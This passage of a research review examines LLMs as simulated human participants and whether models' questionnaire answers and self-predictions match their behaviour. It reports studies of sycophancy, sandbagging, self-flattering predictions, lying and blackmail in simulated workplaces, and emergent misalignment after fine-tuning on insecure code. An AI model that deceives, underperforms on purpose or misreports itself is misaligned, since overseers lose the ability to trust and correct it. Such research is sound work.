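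*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a recent paper by Van Loon and Kanopka, extends calibration to randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for every participant but measure the real outcome for only some. All these versions of calibration require new human answers for each new question. Ludwig and colleagues write that simulated subjects can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of real ones.

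### Checks that need few human answers

Researchers may want to find out whether a model is worth using before they pay for even a small survey. Neumann and colleagues designed their quality checks for this stage. One tests whether the average person's rating lies between men's and women's. A stricter check requires a single mix of men and women to account for the average person's ratings on every claim about a topic.

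Suppose a model rates the harm of two claims, giving each a 2 when answering as men and a 4 when answering as women. When answering as the average person, it gives one claim a 3 and the other a 3.8. Both ratings fall within the possible range of 2 to 4, but they can't describe the same population, because an average of 3 requires half the population to be women and an average of 3.8 requires 90 percent.

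Only 19 of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording passed the stricter check. Some of those passes mean little, because a combination can pass when its answers are too noisy to rule anything out. The model Titan, for example, passed on two topics because its answers were compatible with every possible mix, from all men to all women.

Another check compares model answers with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless and disagree about claims on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4.1 came closest. Its gap between men and women on the obvious claims was statistically significant but, at 0.12 points on a six-point scale, too small to matter.

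The larger problem was with claims about abortion, which women in a small human sample rated about 1.8 points more harmful than men did. The difference was only 0.43 in GPT-4.1's simulated ratings, and GPT-5-mini's ratings were slightly lower for women than for men. GPT-3.5 had tended to exaggerate differences between men and women, but the newer models mostly understated them on divisive topics. A researcher who shrank the newer models' gaps to correct for the exaggeration seen in GPT-3.5 would have made their errors worse.

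Neumann and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims. The fine-tuned model met all the expectations about men and women, but its ratings for the average person became less consistent with its ratings for the two groups. These checks can rule out a model with little effort, but passing them is not evidence of accuracy. A model that always gave 3 for men, 4 for women and 3.5 for the average person would be perfectly consistent, but its ratings would contain no information about the claims.

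### Whom the findings apply to

Psychologists have long worried that they draw conclusions about humanity from samples of mostly Western, educated people. Crockett and Messeri (2025) argue in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that relying on simulated participants could make this problem worse, even though a researcher can prompt a model to answer as a Kenyan farmer as easily as an American student. In their view, researchers would believe their findings to be more general than they are.

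Suppose a psychologist finds an effect among American students, then simulates the experiment in 40 countries with a language model and sees the effect in all of them. All 40 results come from one model, which may have learned about most of those countries largely from what outsiders wrote in English, so they are not independent replications. If the psychologist treats them as replications, they may see no reason to run the study with people in Kenya.

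*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* measured how closely models matched people in different social groups and set four-fifths as the lowest acceptable ratio between groups. Every model fell below that ratio for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

Simulation could also narrow what researchers study. Crockett (2026) warns in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that scientists may mistake the questions automated tools can address for all the questions worth asking. Hullman and colleagues expect models to predict reactions to a written message better than reactions to a tone of voice or a gesture, so researchers who rely on models may come to favour studying written messages. They compare this to cheap online panels, which may have led psychologists to favour studies that fit in a survey. The comparison makes this prediction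 plausible but does not establish it.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique "correct but incomplete" and distinguishes models that replace participants from models that make it easier to study more varied people. Calibration shows how this distinction could work in practice. A corrected estimate applies only to the population that supplied the human sample, so researchers can't use it to extend a finding to people whom nobody has surveyed. But calibration does show which groups the model predicts badly, and researchers could use money saved elsewhere to recruit more people from those groups.

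Anthis and colleagues make a broader case for simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, but they identify five problems: too little variety, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. In one example, players of a game request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Models nearly always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

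Anthis and colleagues consider all five problems tractable. They suggest, for instance, training models on social science data and asking a model to predict what people will do instead of asking it to play a participant. They think simulations are already good enough for pilots and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm, and that complete simulated studies may become possible as models improve.

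The best evidence offered by supporters of simulation is a test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, against 0.84 for members of the public. Simulation clearly captures something about how people respond, but since the public did nearly as well, much of what the model predicted was common sense. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study didn't report how GPT-4 did on the results people found hard to predict, which a scientist would most want to know in advance. They recommend that researchers publish a model's predictions, alongside forecasts by human experts, before collecting human data.

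Anthis and colleagues' position is compatible with most of what Hullman and colleagues say. Both accept simulation for exploring ideas and see promise in combining model answers with human ones, but they differ over complete studies without human participants. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually cover experiments nobody could run on people, such as trying out a major government policy on a whole country. Researchers could not use a human sample to correct the result of such a simulation, so Anthis and colleagues propose testing parts of it on people. This would catch some errors, but a simulation can still be wrong about how the parts interact even if each part is accurate.

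## Whether models behave as their questionnaire answers say

Calibration works because a researcher can put the same question to people and to a model. To check a model's description of itself, however, the researcher has to compare it with the model's behaviour, because people's answers about themselves don't help. Several teams have done this since 2025. Some found almost no relation between self-reports and behaviour, while others found one about as strong as in people.

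### Personality scores and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation, roughly the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, the researchers gave the models a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether they changed their answer. Other tasks tested for implicit bias and for whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

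Psychologists have linked these traits to behaviour in people. Extraverts, for instance, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction known from people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Persona prompts changed the self-reports but not the behaviour. Models told to be agreeable scored much higher on agreeableness but were not consistently more sycophantic.

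This is good evidence against a strong relation but not against a weak one. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Reliably detecting a correlation that small takes about 190 observations, and Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times per task. The largest models also did somewhat better. For the largest Qwen model, the links between traits and behaviour went in the same direction as in people 82 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models.

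Another objection is that questionnaires designed for people may not suit chatbots. Chatbots differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers, and human personality tests don't cover either. A model could describe these behaviors accurately and still give meaningless answers about extraversion.

### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras (2026) tested this objection in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The questionnaire had 300 items about chatbot behaviors such as agreeing with users, hedging and giving more detail than requested. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

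Contreras then looked for groups of items whose answers rose and fell together, a method called factor analysis, and kept 100 items in five groups:

| Factor | How a high scorer describes itself |
| --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
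| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help |

The questionnaire was very reliable. Answers to items in the same group agreed closely, and the two halves of the runs produced nearly the same five factors.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five factors. Three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated every answer except those from its own developer's models.

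People's ratings and judge models' ratings agreed fairly well on how the 25 models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the 25 models' self-reports and the people's ratings was only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human vocabulary therefore can't be the main reason self-reports fail to predict behaviour.

A low correlation could also mean that the ratings were too noisy to correlate with anything. Contreras checked this by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing them. People's ratings of guardedness, the caution factor, had a reliability of 0.62. Random error in the ratings weakens any correlation with them, so even a perfect self-report could only reach the square root of that figure:

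highest possible correlation = √0.62 ≈ 0.79

The actual correlation was −0.14. People could see stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own answers didn't reflect them. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, and people rated it as far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, and people rated it slightly above average.

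Verbosity was a partial exception. Its ratings were noisier, with a reliability of 0.31, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71 percent of that maximum, but with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves wordy wrote barely more words than others (a correlation of 0.12), though they made more unrequested offers of help (0.35).

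Contreras also found a reason not to check self-reports against judge models alone. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer that used only judge models would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the result. Judge models and the models they rate go through similar post-training, so they may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two correlations only just passed a single significance test, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

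The study does not show whether the problem is self-description or only questionnaires. Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and offered four responses, while the rest used a rating from 1 to 5. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, even when the items concerned the same tendency. How models answer questionnaires may have little to do with how they answer ordinary requests.

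### Questionnaire items turned into requests for advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They took statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them to be about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people do this when they are upset. They then used a model to write 16 scenarios for each of 155 statements. In each scenario, a user asks which of two actions to take, and only one fits the statement.

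Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers dropped any that at least one checker rejected. The checkers normally rejected 8 percent of scenarios, but they rejected 87 percent of the 100 that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong statements. The remaining scenarios therefore probably test the statements they came from.

Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7 and then gave advice in the scenarios, 20 times each. They had to recommend one action in at most two sentences. For the main comparison, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which a separate group of ten people disagreed, because if one action is clearly right, a model may recommend it whatever its general tendency.

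All 25 models scored below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In an extreme example from outside the main comparison, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people would have waited, but Grok 4 advised booking.

The contrast between low self-ratings and impulsive advice is limited evidence of a mismatch, because a rating of 4 out of 7 need not correspond to impulsive advice in exactly half of a set of difficult scenarios. The rankings are better evidence, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not give more advice that showed it. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model followed the statements it agreed with most. The relation was inconsistent, and negative for several traits. They interpret the negative results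 as a sign that there is no dependable relation, not that models reliably do the opposite of what they say.

Randomness in the advice can't explain these results. Even in scenarios where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 90 percent of its runs on average. The models had stable tendencies that their questionnaire answers did not describe.

### Specific questions in the same conversation

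Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team that wrote *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that earlier tests had made it too hard to find a relation between models' answers and their behaviour. Those tests asked about broad traits and measured behaviour in a separate conversation. In people, an intention to do a specific thing predicts behaviour much better than a trait does, with a correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour.

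They therefore wrote questions based on the theory of planned behaviour from psychology, which describes how attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control lead to intentions and then to actions. A Big Five item might ask whether a model sees itself as cautious, while one of the new items asked whether it intended to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in this card game. Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks like those in the earlier study. The researchers varied the temperature, system prompt and other settings, and checked whether each model's answers and behaviour changed together.

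| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

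That average leaves out implicit bias, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. But anyone who relied on the models' stated intentions would have wrongly expected these models to make fewer stereotyped associations.

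The results from a shared conversation are also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire may have worked partly as an instruction. Its questions described a way of behaving, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to behave in whichever way the questions described, although nobody told them to.

For sycophancy, the questions seem to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The models' answers were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two conditions. But how sycophantic the models were on the task changed when the questions were removed from the conversation, with a correlation of −0.02 between behaviour with and without them.

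The relation held up much better for honesty. But the researchers measured honesty through the models' confidence ratings, which are also a kind of self-report, so this test is less demanding than the card game. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive relation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B had one of the strongest correlations in a shared conversation (0.72), but it fell to −0.14 in separate ones. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the relation for any model that had lost it.

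### Stated preferences and choices

A preference is easier to check than a personality trait, because a model can name something it likes and then choose or avoid that same thing. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. The answers changed with the wording. Claude Opus 4 most often named consciousness when asked what it would most like to discuss if it could select anything, but liminal and transitional spaces when told to feel free to talk about anything.

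The researchers then built a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move around freely. In some sessions, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room after reading four letters. Entering the room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins, and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In other sessions, the model earned coins for entering, and the room with criticism paid the most.

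Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, though they were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. The models had stated their preferences in separate conversations, so they could not simply have been staying consistent with an earlier answer. The test was small, with ten sessions per model and condition, and all three models came from one developer. A model could also avoid a room full of insults without having any interest in consciousness. Comparing the consciousness room with the coding room is more informative, because both offered ordinary conversation.

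Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* whether preferences affect how models treat users' requests. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can sandbag for its own ends only if its preferences influence its behaviour. In earlier studies, researchers had usually told models how to act, which made it hard to tell whether the models were acting on a preference or following instructions.

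Slama and colleagues measured models' preferences between entities and then looked for effects on three kinds of behaviour. The models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences. Effects on task performance were mixed or absent, according to Zhou and Ackerman's (2026) summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

### Preferences and effort

Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another from a terminal illness. From these choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. The utilities were coherent and correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had set aside for testing.

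The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Zhou and Ackerman paired texts written for an outcome the model ranked high with texts written for one it ranked low. Three judge models that weren't shown the promises picked the better text in each pair.

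| Comparison | How often the first text won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a model an outcome it preferred had no clear effect on the quality of its work. The other comparisons show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that the models could do better. There was also no sign that the offers were too small, since larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did the prospect of saving 1,000 lives.

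This is strong evidence that choosing an outcome in a questionnaire doesn't mean a model will write better to achieve it. The study has no human comparison, though, and many people would write much the same essay whichever good cause benefited. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. They wrote worse texts when the outcome was harmful, but developers train models to avoid such outcomes, so this doesn't necessarily reflect any model's own ranking of outcomes.

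Writing quality is only one measure of effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured persistence by counting how many times models tried to complete a task that would lead to a donation. The number of attempts depended on who would receive the money. A preference may therefore influence whether a model keeps trying even if it doesn't affect the quality of a single piece of writing.

### Choices that models have to carry out

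Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people express in answers, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices with consequences. Studies of models have not always made this distinction. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues as evidence that models' stated and revealed preferences diverge substantially. Gu and colleagues first asked models about a moral principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then had them imagine controlling a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the trolley case is also hypothetical, so the work compares two kinds of statement.

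Wang and colleagues had models carry out the options they chose. In one experiment, 20 models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was greater in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. It could also be caution about mistakes, because a longer list gives a model more chances to get an item wrong.

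In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. A questionnaire could easily miss this form of sycophancy, since a model can say that it values honesty and still avoid questions that test its honesty.

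The models preferred questions that the researchers had written to match what models produce when they can write about anything. This supports Tagliabue and Dung's result with many more models, because the models again chose the subjects they had written about freely. But Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to predict their choices, so the experiments show that models have stable tendencies to choose certain tasks, not that they can report those tendencies.

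*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to direct questions with their behaviour in games played for money. It uses preferences estimated from the answers to predict behaviour in the final round, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Results for their partners' payoffs and for environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

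### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the models reported | Same conversation as the behaviour? | What the researchers compared | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | Broad human traits | No | Runs of the same model | No consistent direction |
| Contreras | General chatbot habits | No | 25 models | Near zero, except perhaps verbosity |
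| Taubenfeld and colleagues | General rules for advice | No | 25 models, and statements within each model | Weak or negative |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Intentions for one task | Yes and no | Runs of the same model | Often strong in the same conversation, mostly lost in separate ones |
| Tagliabue and Dung | Favourite topics | No | Choices by the same model | Positive in some models and conditions |

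The clearest evidence is that how well a model's answers predict its behavior depends on how specific the questions are. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the models, tasks and conversation the same and changed only the questionnaire, and the correlation between answers and behavior on honesty rose from almost zero to 0.67. Contreras wrote items specific to chatbots but not to any particular task. A general statement about refusing ambiguous requests may do little to predict what a model does with one ambiguous request about medicine.

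Giving a model the questionnaire and testing its behaviour in the same conversation also strengthens the relation between the two, but partly because the questions change the behaviour. The stronger relation is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with users who have never seen the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for safety tests meant to predict such behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung's results show that answers and behaviour can be related even in separate conversations, at least when a model states a preference for a topic and then has the chance to choose it.

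The results can also depend on whether researchers compare different models or different runs of one model. In a hypothetical study, three models rate their own caution under two system prompts, and a researcher counts how many of 100 borderline requests each model refuses.

| Model | Self-rated caution, prompt 1 | Refusals, prompt 1 | Self-rated caution, prompt 2 | Refusals, prompt 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
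| A | 4.4 | 10 | 4.6 | 14 |
| B | 3.4 | 20 | 3.6 | 24 |
| C | 2.4 | 30 | 2.6 | 34 |

Each model refuses more under the prompt that makes it rate itself as more cautious, so its self-report is a useful sign of change. But model A rates itself as the most cautious and refuses the least, and a company that used self-reports to rank the models by caution would get the order exactly backwards. Contreras compared models with each other, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested changes within each model, so their results can both be right. This difference can't explain all the conflicting findings, because Taubenfeld and colleagues made both kinds of comparison and found no dependable relation in either.

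How well a model's stated preferences predict its behaviour also depends on the kind of behaviour. Slama and colleagues found that preferences carried over to advice and refusals much more clearly than to task performance, and Zhou and Ackerman found no effect on writing quality. Recommending a charity is close to stating a preference for it, whereas writing a better essay to benefit that charity requires the preference to affect an unrelated task.

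No study has yet separated all these explanations. A researcher could do so by asking Contreras's 25 models how they would respond to specific kinds of request, giving them such requests in separate conversations, and having people rate the answers. If the self-reports then ranked the models in the same order as the ratings did, the earlier failure would have been due mainly to overly general questions.

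## Whether a model's self-report draws on knowledge of itself

A self-report can match a model's behaviour without drawing on knowledge of that model in particular. Suppose a chatbot says it would apologise if a user pointed out a mistake, and it does. Nearly every chatbot apologises, and a lot of text about chatbots mentions this, so another chatbot could have given the same correct answer about this one.

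Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. It also describes a model that could estimate the temperature setting that had produced its text. This seemed to be privileged access but was not, because a different model given the same prompt and text could estimate the setting equally well.

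Researchers can test for privileged access by asking a model to predict the behaviour of AI assistants in general as well as its own, which is called a generic-subject control. Suppose a model abandons correct answers under pressure from the user on 40 percent of law questions and 10 percent of maths questions, and it had predicted 35 and 15 percent. If it predicts the same figures for assistants in general, its answer about itself may draw only on general knowledge about assistants, even though it is close to its actual behaviour. Stronger evidence of self-knowledge would be a model that, unlike other models, gives in more on maths than on law, and predicts this about itself but not about assistants in general.

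### Nine evaluations with a generic-subject control

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this control on a large scale. Seven of their nine evaluations measured demographic bias, sycophancy, general knowledge, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in simulated workplaces. The other two used a simulated airline help desk and recorded how often a model broke company policy or passed the customer to a human.

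The study tested nine models in 12 entries. Six small or medium-sized models had one entry each. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had two each, one with reasoning switched off and one with reasoning set to low.

Each evaluation had several conditions, such as the school subjects in the sycophancy test. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition and asked it to predict that rate. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which does not show whether the predictions are too low overall.

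| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions, read by the model | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a separate model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, question about the model itself | 0.24 |
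| Exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless. Showing a model the exact questions helped, but the model did about as well when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's own record was also no more useful to it than to an outside reader.

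The figure of 0.35 for other models' predictions makes the case against self-knowledge look stronger than it is, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by checking each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for the others', so a model's answers described other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own.

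These results could not show self-knowledge about behaviours that all the models share. On general knowledge, the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4 percent of the reliably measured variation was specific to one model. Demographic bias is a better test because roughly three quarters of the variation was specific to one model. The correlation for demographic bias was 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or AI agents in general.

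On the two airline evaluations, models did better when asked about themselves, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But each model had only seven conditions to predict and saw only the start of a long interaction, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Across all the evaluations, predictions based on the exact questions added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, but models could have achieved this by reading the questions carefully, without any self-knowledge.

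The wording might also have favoured the question about AI agents in general. "How often would you do this?" prompts a statement of principle, whereas a question about AI agents prompts an estimate. Models did answer exactly zero more often when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions so that they never addressed the model, and changed only the subject of the final question. In this check on six models, the correlations with the exact questions were 0.37 for the model itself and 0.38 for assistants in general.

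### A model that predicts it will never give in

The sycophancy evaluation shows how a self-report can fail. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record whether the model switches. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would switch, it predicted 0 percent for every subject. The table below uses invented figures for the measured rates.

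| Subject | How often the model gives in | Its prediction for itself | How often other models give in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| History | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Maths | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The model's predictions are 30 points too low on average. They are also the same for all three subjects, so they don't help a developer decide which one needs attention. Because the predictions don't vary, their correlation with the measured rates can't be calculated, and Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as zero. A developer could rank the subjects correctly from the other models' rates, without questioning this model.

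In the real data, Llama's behaviour across subjects had a correlation of 0.37 with other models' behaviour, but only 0.20 with Llama's own predictions when it saw the exact questions. In Blandfort and Pawar's example, Llama also predicted 0 percent for a capable AI assistant, so asking the generic question does not always produce a more realistic answer.

Models usually made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On general knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

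Models' predictions about themselves can be more flattering than their predictions about AI agents and also more accurate. When models had only a description of the test that rewarded wrong answers, their predictions were on average 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents. But over all nine evaluations, predictions from a description were 19 points too low for the models themselves and 7 points too low for AI agents, so a developer should not be reassured when a model says it would never do something harmful.

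Larger models did not clearly give more accurate self-reports. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Across the 12 entries, more knowledgeable models tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant. The study therefore does not rule out a modest improvement with scale. The frontier models were sometimes better at predicting behaviour when given the exact questions, but this improvement also appeared when they were asked about AI agents in general.

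### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their own replies to prompts. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of its response would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They also asked models whether a number they produced would be even, or whether a choice they made would favour wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

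Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same behaviour for comparison. They tested all the models on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

| Model predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
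| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Both models had seen the same number of examples, so extra training data cannot explain the advantage. Greater general ability cannot explain it either, because each model was better at predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama also levelled off at about 35 percent, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap.

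In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new predictions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

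These controls do not rule out the possibility, pointed out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models behave differently. That study compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage. Comparing Llama with a near-identical model would be a harder test than comparing it with GPT-4o.

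Even if models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, it may not extend to the questions that matter for safety. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second character of its reply simulates the reply internally and then reads off that character. This would explain why the models failed on longer replies, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer with 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

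Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training on four newer or similar models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model computes a single reply when it processes a prompt, so training can teach it to report a feature of that reply. Under this hypothesis, no single computation includes how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Researchers could test this by examining the models' activations.

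They also trained models directly on their own rates of behaviour. The models became better at predicting those rates, but the training also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports the more positive finding that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, although success on one task does not readily carry over to others. This is compatible with poor self-reports about general tendencies, since a model might have access to some facts about itself and not others.

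### Models that describe what training did to them

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to have a new habit and then ask the model about it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, without describing these habits in the training data. The models could later describe the habits, for example in outputs stating that their code was insecure.

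The prompt contained no examples of the behaviour, so the models' self-reports could not have come from there. But the training examples did show the behaviour, and another model might have inferred it from the same examples. The self-reports would not count as introspection under the definition Binder and colleagues use, because the knowledge could come from the training data. They are still useful to a developer who doesn't know what a large set of training data has taught a model.

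Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether a model's self-descriptions stay accurate when its behaviour changes again. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse this effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

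At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves in four ways, including choosing between two words and giving a number. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three sizes.

| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
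| Original models | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
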